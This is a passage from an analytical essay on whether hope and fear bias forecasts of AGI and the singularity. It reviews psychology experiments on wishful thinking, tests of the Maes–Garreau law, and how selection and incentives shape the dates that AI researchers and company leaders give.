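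Guessing probably explains why wanting an outcome affects people's predictions more than their probability judgments. If half the cards in a pack are pictures, predicting a picture is no better or worse than predicting a non-picture, so people may as well name the card they want. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) calls this biased guessing and reports five experiments that support the explanation. The pattern also appeared in later experiments that didn't use cards. Experimenters led people to prefer one contestant, then showed them most of a close basketball game or endurance race. People favoured that contestant more when predicting the winner than when judging how likely each result was.

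Someone who says "AGI will arrive in my lifetime" may be guessing in this way, and might answer 50% if asked for a probability. Asking for one is therefore an easy first check. It may not remove all of the bias, though, because nobody can work out the right answer for AGI the way people can for a jar of beads, by looking at the beads.

### Contests and football

Researchers have run fewer experiments on outcomes whose odds people can't calculate. Krizan and Windschitl could pool only five, with 409 people. The average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small, and the results varied widely. In two experiments, Price put people on arbitrary teams, and they rated their own dart throwers' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. Bar-Hillel and Budescu found that the promise of a lottery ticket slightly raised people's estimates of how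 likely a story's outcome was. They found no such effect for stock market movements, but in that case they also offered $20 for the most accurate answer, which may have suppressed the effect.

Two of these experiments suggest how a wish might influence belief. W. P. Klein promised people $15 if a particular contestant won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. The promise biased people who had first heard the result of the opening round, but not those who knew nothing else about the contest, which suggests that the wish affected how people used the evidence. This fits Kunda's point that people need a justification for believing what they want.

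Krizan and Windschitl ran a trivia contest in which people earned more if their teammate won. People were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones such as baroque music. One explanation is that they thought so much about their teammate that they forgot the opponent would also struggle with baroque music. If so, wanting something can lead people to give too much weight to whatever they notice about it, including its weaknesses. Someone who wants AGI and reads mainly about its failures could become too pessimistic about its chances.

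These wishes were mild and temporary, whereas football fans have strong and lasting ones. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is optimism real?*, asked fans of the National Football League (NFL) to predict the winner of a single game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest had no favourite in their game. The researchers promised $5 or $50 for a correct prediction, to see whether fans would stay optimistic when it could cost them money. Even at $50, a team's fans were much more likely than neutral fans to predict that it would win.

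Massey and colleagues (2011) followed NFL fans through the 2008 season. According to Pacific Standard's *Hope Springs Eternal for NFL Fans*, 386 fans predicted every game each week and could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy. They were still optimistic about their own teams after a whole season of practice and results.

But nobody assigned these fans to their teams at random, so other differences between them may explain some of their optimism. In a 2015 study of the NFL, the University of Oxford reported that fans expected more wins in total than the league's schedule allowed. Fans as a group were therefore too optimistic, but that doesn't show that desire was the cause. Bradley Love, the senior author, suggested that following a team intensely can produce bias by itself, because people notice their own team improving and forget that other teams are too. A researcher who follows every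 advance in AI might overrate its progress in the same way without hoping for anything.

### Misreading a threat

Most of the laboratory studies offered people something to gain, but Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, threatened them with a bad outcome. In their first experiment, a striped pattern flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds and participants had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of those directions, they had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer had no effect on the shock, and the researchers paid them for accuracy, so they had a reason to report what they saw.

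Participants were worse at recognising a pattern when it meant they might get a shock. The researchers found the same effect when they replaced the shock with a loss of money and tried other tasks.

| Threat | Participants | Task | How much less accurate people were on threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 60 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 4.1 percentage points |
| Losing money | 221 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 16.5 points |
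| Losing money | 426 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns | 4.3 points |
| Losing money | 407 | Say which colour most of 100 dots are | 8.5 points |
| Losing money, or missing a gain | 600 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | About 14 points for losses; about 5 points the other way for gains |

Across the first four experiments, people identified an average of 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. Engelmann and colleagues repeated the shock experiment with 50 more people and found the effect again. In the original shock experiment, participants stated their confidence as a percentage, and the bias in these figures was about as large as the bias in their answers. So asking for a number doesn't always remove wishful thinking, though the experiments with cards and beads might suggest that it does.

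The bias grew when the patterns were harder to read. With shocks, it was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. Larger payments for accuracy mostly made no difference, even when the larger bonus was 200 times the smaller one. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they remained just as biased. The exception was the dot task, where people could improve their answers by counting, and a larger bonus did reduce the bias among those who sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time, which left little room for wishful thinking.

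These results are hard to apply to beliefs about AI. The participants were judging something they had just seen and had to answer within seconds, and the researchers warn against assuming the effect is the same size in other settings. Still, the threat made people more likely to believe that they were safe. If the same thing happens with AI, people who are frightened of a catastrophe should tend to underestimate the risk.

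The experiment on gains found no wishful thinking, so hopeful believers in a singularity may not all be equally prone to it. Someone who looks forward to abundance is hoping for a gain, while someone who sees AI as the only escape from death is facing a loss, as the anxious participants were. The second person's prediction would deserve more suspicion, even if both gave the same date for the singularity.

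### Choosing how far to inflate a belief

People can hold biased beliefs that cost them money without being foolish. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) observe that people enjoy looking forward to good things, so a hopeful belief gives pleasure now but leads to worse decisions later. In their model, people hold the beliefs that best balance that pleasure against the worse decisions over their lives.

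Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence gives a woman a 20% chance of living to benefit from an AI cure for ageing. Each percentage point she adds to this gives her hope that she values at $20. It also leads her to save too little for old age, at a cost of $1 multiplied by the square of the number of points added. If she adds x points, her net benefit is:

20x − x²

Adding one percentage point to her belief gives her $20 of hope for $1 of damage. Adding 10 points gives her $200 of hope for $100 of damage, which is the largest net gain she can get, so she ends up believing 30%. Adding 20 points gives her $400 of hope for $400 of damage, which leaves no net gain.

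The harm from a mistaken belief grows with the square of the error, because doubling the error changes roughly twice as many decisions and makes each mistake about twice as bad on average. A tiny error changes few decisions, and those were choices between nearly equal options. This is why Brunnermeier and Parker find that a little optimism typically makes people better off. It brings noticeable pleasure and does almost no harm.

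How many points she adds depends on how much her mistakes cost her. If they cost her five times as much, she adds only 2 points. If her brother will cover half of her losses, each squared point costs her 50 cents, so she adds 20 points and reaches 40%. The total damage is then $400, of which her brother pays $200. An official or a company leader whose mistakes mostly harm other people is in a similar position.

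Engelmann and colleagues used a version of this model in which deceiving oneself also takes mental effort, and takes more when the evidence is clear. The model correctly predicted more bias when patterns were harder to read. It also predicted that a larger bonus for accuracy would reduce the bias, but the bonus did so only when it led people to gather better evidence. Finally, it predicted that a larger possible loss would increase the bias, but raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious and had no statistically significant effect on their bias.

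The researchers therefore proposed that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is, but not beyond it. In the example, if the woman could read the evidence as supporting anything from 15% to 35%, she would believe 35% however much the mistake harmed her. Penalizing her for errors would then do little good unless it got her to study the evidence more carefully.

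### Does fear of death drive the belief?

Critics who attribute belief in the singularity to fear of death can appeal to terror management theory, according to which people cope with knowing they will die partly by holding on to their culture's values. Reminding people of death should therefore make them defend those values more strongly. Several hundred studies seemed to support this, and a 2010 review put the average effect at 0.82 standard deviations, which is large.

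There were reasons to distrust this record. The research blog Replicability-Index pointed out that hardly any of the published effects were below zero. Results from small studies vary so much that some should be negative by chance, even when the theory is right. The scarcity of negative results suggests that researchers left disappointing findings unpublished.

For *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein, Cook and colleagues repeated a well-known terror management experiment from 1994 with more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories, some of which had help from the original authors. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), and the original finding did not replicate under any conditions. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020) analysed the data in many ways, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.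 A separate project, *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested 101 people in Norway and 784 Americans online, and its replication attempts also failed.

One part of the theory has held up better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 11 countries and confirmed that a reminder of death brings death-related thoughts to mind. That is a much smaller claim, since a person can think about death without changing their beliefs.

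Even if the replications had succeeded, terror management theory would fit the critics' argument poorly. It predicts that people will defend the values they already have, so a reminder of death should strengthen a devout Christian's belief in heaven rather than lead them to Kurzweil's ideas. At most, it might strengthen belief in technological rescue among people who already hold it. The failed replications don't rule out that fear of death shaped a particular person's belief, because a short reminder in a laboratory is very different from decades of dreading death. But critics can no longer cite terror management as an established law and apply it to Kurzweil.

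### How far AI forecasting invites wishful thinking

Of the conditions under which wanting something makes people believe it, ambiguous evidence has the best experimental support, and the evidence in AI forecasting is often ambiguous. Researchers can say fairly precisely how a current system scores on a mathematics test. They can't say nearly as precisely what that score implies about the date of AGI, and they don't agree on what AGI is. Someone who wants an early date can emphasise rising scores, while someone who wants a late one can emphasise the small effects on employment so far, and both would seem reasonable to an outsider. The bias should therefore be smaller in forecasts of next year's test scores than in forecasts of a singularity in 2045.

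Late feedback ought to matter as well, because people have less reason to restrain a hope when nobody will check it for decades. Long-range AI forecasts meet this condition, since a forecaster who is 70 now may never learn whether the singularity came in 2045. But the experimental support is weaker here, and even quick feedback may not do much to curb optimism. The football fans saw results every week and stayed optimistic, perhaps because a fan can always blame a defeat on an injury or the referee. AI forecasters can similarly explain a missed date by a shortage of chips or a change in the definition.

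Some forecasters have more to lose from being wrong than others. A commentator who predicts AGI by 2030 may lose nothing if it doesn't arrive, while an investor could lose a fortune and someone who stopped saving could be poor in old age. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the commentator should be the most biased of the three. The experiments give less reason to trust the investor, since people who stood to lose money by being wrong usually stayed biased unless they could get clearer evidence through effort. An investor in AI can study how a test works or try out a system, but can't learn what will happen in 2045 that way.

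The biases in these experiments are also small compared with disagreements about AI. A shift of 3 to 10 percentage points, like the one found among the dart throwers' teammates, would not turn a 5% chance of AGI by 2035 into a 90% chance. People want to escape death far more than they want a teammate to win at darts, but it isn't safe to assume that the bias grows in proportion to the wish, because £5 losses did not produce a clearly larger bias than £0.10 losses.

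## Testing whether AI forecasts follow the forecaster's hopes

If hope shifts AI forecasts, the dates people give should depend partly on facts about themselves, and age is the easiest of these to check. Someone who wants AI to save them from death needs it to arrive while they are alive, so a wishful 60-year-old should expect it sooner than a wishful 30-year-old. The Maes–Garreau law is based on this idea, and several researchers have compared it with published forecasts.

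### Where the law came from

In 1993 Pattie Maes gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a technology and art festival in Linz, Austria. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) quotes an account by her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who was there. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would download their consciousness into silicon. She plotted the dates they gave against the years they would turn 70, and Brooks recalled that the two matched for everyone.

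Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). It isn't clear how many people she plotted or how close a date had to be to count as a match. The Ars Electronica festival catalogue lists a different text under her name, "Building Artificial Creatures". Maes thought the wish to live on in silicon was male, since women who go through pregnancy have a more concrete way of copying themselves. But all the colleagues she had in mind were men, so she had no women to compare them with.

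Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, then collected all the predictions of the singularity he could find, along with the predictors' birthdates. Assuming they would live to 100, half of the predictors expected it within their lifetimes. The journalist Joel Garreau had suspected that people place many other technologies within their own lifespans. Kelly combined the two hunches into a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. His count is poor support for a law about "most" predictions, since it reached only half, and only by assuming that everyone would live unusually long.

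Kelly also offered an explanation that doesn't involve wishful thinking. People find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so the futures they can imagine tend to fall within their lifetimes. He also noticed that people expected many things around 2040, including a peak in world population and China's economy overtaking that of the United States. Neither event would help anyone escape death, so forecasters may favor dates a few decades away whatever they hope for.

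### Before I die, or just before I die

Under Kelly's law, people predict that the technology will arrive before they die. Maes reported a stronger pattern, in which people predict that it will arrive just before they die. Only the stronger pattern would be surprising, because anyone who expects AI fairly soon fits Kelly's law without having thought about death at all.

Suppose that forecasters of every age say "20 years" and all expect to live to 80:

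| Age of forecaster | Age when AI arrives | When AI arrives | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 30 years before expected death | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 40 | 60 | 20 years before | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 50 | 70 | 10 years before | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 60 | 80 | At expected death | Fits | Fits |
| 70 | 90 | 10 years after | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

The 40-year-old would contradict the weak version only by predicting a wait of more than 40 years. The 60-year-old fits even the strong version, but only by coincidence, because he gives the same answer as everybody else. To show that death influences the forecasts, a critic needs evidence that they vary with age. If the strong version were true, 40-year-olds would say about 40 years and 60-year-olds about 20.

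Kurzweil seems to fit the strong version perfectly. He was born in 1948 and first predicted, 30 years ahead, that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, the year he turns 81. He has kept that date, whereas someone who habitually said "30 years" would by now be predicting the 2050s. But he would have kept it whether he trusted his chart of computing prices or wanted to be alive for human-level AI.

### Fifty-five predictions

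The best-known test comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Both worked at institutes that took the singularity seriously, and one of these, the Singularity Institute, supplied the data. They had more reason to defend believers than to embarrass them, but much of what they reported was unflattering.

Two researchers for the institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, including arguments that it was impossible. Armstrong and Sotala found that 95 of these gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, or the median answer in a survey of experts. He didn't adjust the dates of people who had predicted machines somewhat below or well above human level.

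This took a good deal of judgement. "Within thirty years" could be a range, which gives a midpoint of 15 years, or a deadline, which gives 30. That 15-year difference is larger than the window Armstrong and Sotala later used.

For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the predictor would die. In 12 of the 55 (22%), the predicted arrival of AI fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after. They concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

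But the 22% should be compared with the share of predictions that would fall in that window by chance. Suppose the gaps between the predicted arrival of AI and the predictor's death were spread evenly from 30 years before to 30 years after. The window covers 10 of those 60 years, so about 17% of predictions, or nine of the 55, would fall inside it even if concern about dying had no effect on the forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala found twelve, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in five.

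Their sample of 55 was also too small to reliably find a modest effect. By the usual standard, the count would have to reach about 16, or 29%, before researchers ruled out luck. If the true share were 25%, 1.5 times what chance would produce, a sample of that size would usually miss it. Their result can rule out what Maes described, where everybody's date matched, but it can't rule out that a minority of forecasters fit their dates to their lifespans. A larger sample may be possible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, reports that by 2018 AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, had counted about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, of varying quality.

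The 17% benchmark is rough as well, because real gaps aren't evenly spread. Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* covers an earlier version of the analysis, in which six of 37 people (16%) fell within the window. Sotala listed all 37 gaps there, which run from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after it. If gaps are that scattered, fewer than 17% would fall in the window by chance, and the twelve predictions look slightly more impressive. But if most forecasters are in their fifties and sixties and say "20 years", more than 17% would fall there by chance.

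The window is also odd, because it counts a prediction that AI will arrive four years after the forecaster's death as support for the law, though that AI would do the forecaster no good, and counts a prediction of AI eight years before death as evidence against it. In Sotala's list, nine of the 37 gaps fall in the ten years up to expected death, compared with three in the decade before that and five in the decade after. This cluster is weak support for the law, because anyone who picks a window after seeing the data can usually find one, and people of about 50 who say "20 years" would produce this one even if fear of death played no part.

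Even the weak version of the law did badly. When Sotala counted only each person's earliest prediction and assumed a life of 80 years, 19 of 46 people expected AI in their lifetimes. This count is slightly biased against the law, because he included people of unknown age only when their predicted date was so distant that they would obviously be dead by then.

### Age and the length of the wait

A fairer test would pair each predicted wait with the age of a randomly chosen predictor, count how many predicted dates fall just before that person's expected death, and repeat this thousands of times. If the real pairs produce no more such dates than the shuffled ones, age has no visible influence on the predictions.

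The correlation between age and predicted wait gives much of the same information. If everyone followed the strong version of the law and expected to live to 80, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, and the correlation would be −1. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses a cleaned version of the same collection without the survey summaries, gives a correlation of −0.017. Older people expected AI slightly sooner, but the difference is too small to mean anything.

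AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes from this that the law, if it applies to human-level AI at all, is either very weak or hidden by some other effect. For example, older researchers have lived through more failed promises, and the resulting caution could offset their stronger reason to hope that AI arrives soon. A few people who predict a wait of a century or more can also hide a weak pattern among the rest.

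Maes's result and this one could both be right, because they concern different predictions. Maes looked at people who expected to download their minds, which would save them from death directly, whereas a machine that can do a person's job would not. AI Impacts therefore thinks it plausible that the law holds for uploading or the singularity but fails for human-level AI. But Kelly reports that Maes's colleagues expected a superhuman AI to develop mind downloading straight away, and anyone who believes that would predict nearly the same date for both. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat Maes's test on people who predict uploading and publish the data this time.

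### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for another piece of folklore, that predictors always say AI is 15 to 25 years away. Of the 95 dated predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The suspected motive is career interest, since a date that close makes the predictor's work sound important, but the predictor will probably have retired by the time it proves wrong.

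Armstrong and Sotala split these predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, found that the two sets looked much alike, and concluded that expertise added nothing. The split was wrong. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. The column they used recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". An expert who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks each ended up in both groups because they had justified their several predictions in different ways.

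Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the finding about experts nine years after Grace's post. The error doesn't affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which didn't use that column. The cluster also remained when Armstrong recounted after the correction, with 36% of predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead, though the share differed a good deal between professional groups.

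Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These had much the same spread of waits as the whole collection, so they suspected that recent forecasters were making the same errors as those who had failed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose three people predicted AI in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one saying it would take 10 years, one 20 and one 30. By 2011 six of the nine predictions have failed: three for 10 years, two for 20 and one for 30. Short predictions fail first, so the failures lean towards short waits even though people's habits never changed. If the failures instead have the same spread of waits as the whole collection, habits probably did change.

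AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 were similar. Six public predictions from before 1980 all gave a shorter time to AI than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen less than 2% of the time by chance. But when the researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in those early decades, their median answer was 50 years, longer than most survey medians since. The public predictions may have been shorter because the people who expected AI soonest were more likely to publish.

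More recent forecasters have not kept predicting the same wait. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) notes that in January 2022 the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2055, 33 years away. By June 2025 the median was 2033, eight years away. A forecaster who always expected a 33-year wait would by then have predicted 2058.

### When a constant wait is reasonable

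People often treat an unchanging "20 years" as proof that a forecaster isn't thinking. It can be perfectly consistent. Suppose that in every year before AI arrives, it has the same probability p of arriving. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If AI has the same chance p of arriving each year, a median wait of 20 years means that (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.5, so p is about 3.4%. If 20 years pass without AI, the chance for the following year is still 3.4%, and the median wait is 20 years again. Similarly, failing to roll a six ten times doesn't make a six more likely on the next roll.

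A forecaster could therefore say "20 years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 without contradicting herself. But she gave AI a 50% chance of arriving in each of three 20-year periods, so the chance that it would arrive in none of them was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. AI's failure to arrive counts against her, but only weakly, since it was as likely as tossing three heads in a row. With a median of 30 years, which is closer to the public predictions, the chance of 60 years without AI rises to 25%.

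She should still have become less sure of the 3.4%. Suppose that in 1960 she had thought a median of 20 years and a median of 100 years equally likely. With a 100-year median, the chance of 60 years without AI was about 66%, roughly five times the chance with a 20-year median. By 2020 she should have given the 100-year median a probability of about 84%, if her only evidence was that 60 years had passed without AI.

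But computers also became vastly more powerful over those decades, and she could reasonably have shortened her expected wait in response. Her answer might then have stayed constant because two adjustments happened to cancel out, with the years without AI lengthening the wait and the progress in computing shortening it. This is possible, but a listener should want her to describe both adjustments.

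Under other rules, the predicted wait can grow over time. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed estimating how much longer something will last from its present age alone, giving it an even chance of lasting at least as long again. Counting from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, his rule would have given a median wait for human-level AI of 10 years in 1960 and 70 years in 2020. Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that Gott ignores everything else one might know about the thing, which for AI would include everything researchers have built since 1950. So neither a steady nor a growing wait shows that a forecaster is rational, and AI Impacts considers a steady wait only weak evidence that people ignore what is happening around them.

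### Do hopeful people expect AI sooner?

Age is an indirect measure of hope, since many old people don't want to live forever and many young people do. AI Impacts suggests a more direct test: checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner, as they should if wishful thinking drives forecasts.

The answer would be hard to interpret. Fear could produce the same result as hope, since frightened forecasters might forecast a later arrival for AI, much as people misread the threatening patterns in the electric shock experiments. But someone who expects AI soon also has grounds to expect a worse outcome, because people would have less time to make it safe. This would produce the opposite result and could hide wishful thinking in the data. People whose sense of purpose depends on an approaching catastrophe would push the figures in the same direction.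 If the survey found no link, hope might have no effect, or several effects might have cancelled out.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came close to running the test. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 answered. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when people should build it. Respondents could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

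Participants who wanted AGI sooner tended to think of AI as a tool that people can control. They were more likely to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who never wanted it built gave an average of 1.8.

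Field didn't ask when respondents expected AGI to arrive. The closest item was a statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. This is a poor substitute for a date, because people who expect AGI at the same time can differ in how much they worry about it. The safety researchers mostly wanted AGI late and were the least likely to agree with that statement, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. But there were only about ten of them, and people who think AGI is close have an obvious reason to go into safety research. The response rate was about 10%, so those who answered may also differ from those who didn't.

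Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts about both the timing and the outcomes of digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 20% chance that such systems will exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The average rating for the welfare of digital minds was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), and a fifth of those who answered expected that welfare to be negative overall.

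The welfare question is useful here because participants had to assume that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040. Everyone therefore rated the same scenario, and nobody gave a more pessimistic answer just because they expected less time to prepare. But the question concerns whether the machines will be happy. An expert could expect happy machines and still dread what they will do to people, or hope that AI will cure her illness without having any view on whether AI will be happy. Also, only 52 people answered the question, so a correlation between hope and timing would have to reach about 0.27 before researchers could normally distinguish it from chance.

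The Forecasting Research Institute had a much larger panel in its 2026 survey, and its questions are closer to what the test needs. It asked people whether AI would be good or bad for the United States over the next 20 years, and when AI would manage software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, succeeding 80% of the time. The group figures line up exactly as a critic would hope:

| Group | Expect a positive effect on the US | Median year for eight-hour tasks |
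|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 2028 |
| Experts | 57.5% | 2030 |
| General public | 42.0% | 2037 |

The more hopeful groups gave earlier dates, but there are only three groups, and they differ in many ways besides hope. Superforecasters and AI experts probably follow AI more closely than most people do, which could make them both more impressed by its progress and more aware of its uses. The group figures could also look the same even if the most hopeful members within each group gave the latest dates. The test requires data on each person's hope and date, and a comparison of people with similar knowledge of AI.

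### Whether the wish or the belief came first

Even with individual answers, a correlation wouldn't show that wishing changed anyone's forecast. Field found that people who want AGI soon also believe it is controllable. Wanting the technology could have led them to believe this, but the belief could just as easily have led them to want it. Someone who thinks a new vaccine is safe, for example, will want regulators to approve it quickly.

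The same goes for hope and forecast dates. A person who becomes convinced that AI is only a few years away, and that she can do nothing to stop it, might become hopeful about it because the alternative is unpleasant. In a survey, she would look like someone whose hope had influenced her forecast, even though she made the forecast before she became hopeful.

One way to test whether beliefs shape wishes is to change people's beliefs and see whether their wishes change too. Field gave participants randomly chosen passages to read, including warnings about AI and an ordinary news article, then asked for their views again. Their views barely changed, so the experiment was a weak test of whether wishes follow beliefs.

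Testing the other direction, whether hopes shape forecasts, would mean changing what people want without telling them anything new about AI. Researchers can't ethically give anyone a stronger reason to fear death, but a serious illness can. If members of a forecasting panel predicted earlier dates for AI milestones after a serious diagnosis, while similar members who stayed healthy did not, wishful thinking would be a good explanation. It wouldn't be the only one, since people who are ill may start reading about AI in medicine and learn something the others don't know. A researcher could check for this by also asking about the date of an AI milestone that has no bearing on health.

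## Separating wishful thinking from selection and incentives

People who work on AI often expect advanced AI sooner than people who don't. Critics tend to attribute this gap to wishful thinking, but it could have other causes. People who already expected advanced AI soon may be the ones who took jobs in the field. Employers, investors and donors may reward people for predicting early dates. Insiders may also know things that outsiders don't.

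### How early forecasters fill a field

Suppose, with invented figures, that 3,000 students have each thought about when human-level AI will arrive. A third expect it in 10 years, a third in 30 and a third in 100, so the median is 30 years. Students who expect AI soon are more likely to go and work on it:

| Expected wait | Students | Share who join the field | Number who join | Number who stay out |
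|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| 30 years | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 980 |

Of the 420 students who join the field, 300 expect AI in 10 years, so the median forecast in the field is 10 years. A journalist who surveyed the field would find a median 20 years earlier than the median for all the students, even though nobody changed their mind.

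The median forecast among the students who stay out is still 30 years, because losing 300 early forecasters makes little difference to a group of 2,580. The same 300 make a big difference to a group of 420 that gains them, so AI Impacts expects selection to distort the forecasts of a small field much more than those of everyone outside it.

AI Impacts adds that optimists can gather in a field without harming forecasts unless they publish more predictions than other people do. In the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, AI Impacts counted 41 public statements since 2000, 29 of them by AI or AGI researchers. If the students who joined the field published the same share of predictions, about 58% of all published predictions would be 10 years, and so would the median.

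Selection doesn't show which date is right. If AI does arrive in 10 years, most of the students who joined will have predicted it correctly. Selection also doesn't rule out wishful thinking, because hope may be why a third of the students expected AI in 10 years in the first place.

### From a gap of two decades to almost none

AI Impacts found in its historical data that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. People outside AI gave even later dates, but the data included very few of them.

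Selection would produce this gap, because someone who thinks human-level AI is feasible soon has more reason to specialise in it. But expertise could explain the gap equally well, since AGI researchers think about the route to human-level AI for a living and a specialist in speech recognition may never have needed to. AI Impacts accepts this, and adds that wishful thinking could also contribute, as could the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. It therefore treats two decades as a probable upper limit on the effect of selection.

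More recent surveys have found much smaller differences between fields. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. They made 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32. They consider this similar to what chance would produce, and conclude that the groups make much the same predictions.

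That claim is slightly too strong. Chance alone should produce about 20 significant differences, and if the comparisons were independent, it would produce 32 or more only about once in a hundred tries. They aren't independent, because the same people answered many questions, so a few enthusiasts in one group could make it differ on several questions at once. The groups were also small enough that the comparisons could miss modest differences. The results are consistent with small differences between fields, but make large ones unlikely.

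A separate survey supports this. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to divide 100% probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6% and superforecasters gave it 45.0%. Among the AI company staff and policy researchers, a quarter gave it 16.5% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Forecasts therefore differed far more among people in the same field than the averages differed between fields.

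In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, the same employer and the same data often reach very different conclusions. An employer's interests can't explain why two of its employees disagree.

Selection can also make fields look more alike than they are. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed a survey that took eight hours on average. An economist who considers AI a passing fad has little reason to spend that long on the survey, even for $100 an hour. About a third of the economists in the final sample already worked on AI. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but this can't supply the missing views of economists who had no interest in AI.

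The choice of forecasters can move the median forecast by decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of volunteers, 73% of whom claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the volunteers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median date 20 years later, 2050, even though its definition of AGI was less demanding and excluded jobs that are mainly physical.

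It isn't clear why AI Impacts found a gap of two decades when the newer surveys found such a small one. The old figures may have been due to chance, since only 13 of the statements since 2000 came from AGI researchers and only 16 from other AI researchers. The questions also differ, because much of the new panel's work concerns specific developments by 2030.

Another possibility is that selection has weakened. Twenty years ago AGI was a fringe subject, and few people would have chosen a career in it unless they expected AGI fairly soon. AI companies now attract many people who mainly want an interesting, well-paid job. If the shares of students joining the field were 12%, 10% and 8% instead of 30%, 10% and 2%, the median in the field would be 30 years, the same as outside it.

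### Company leaders and the panel

The leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress than the experts do. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' public predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the expert panel rejected dates that early. The median expert also expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow 2% by 2030. When someone wrote online that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk replied that the estimate was about right.

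Panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match. The average expert's estimate for rapid progress, the description closest to the leaders' claims, was 23%. This is one of the panel's best-known figures on this disagreement, and the institute first reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about panel members' future choices.

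Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 23%, but so might someone who saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it and otherwise expected nobody to. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

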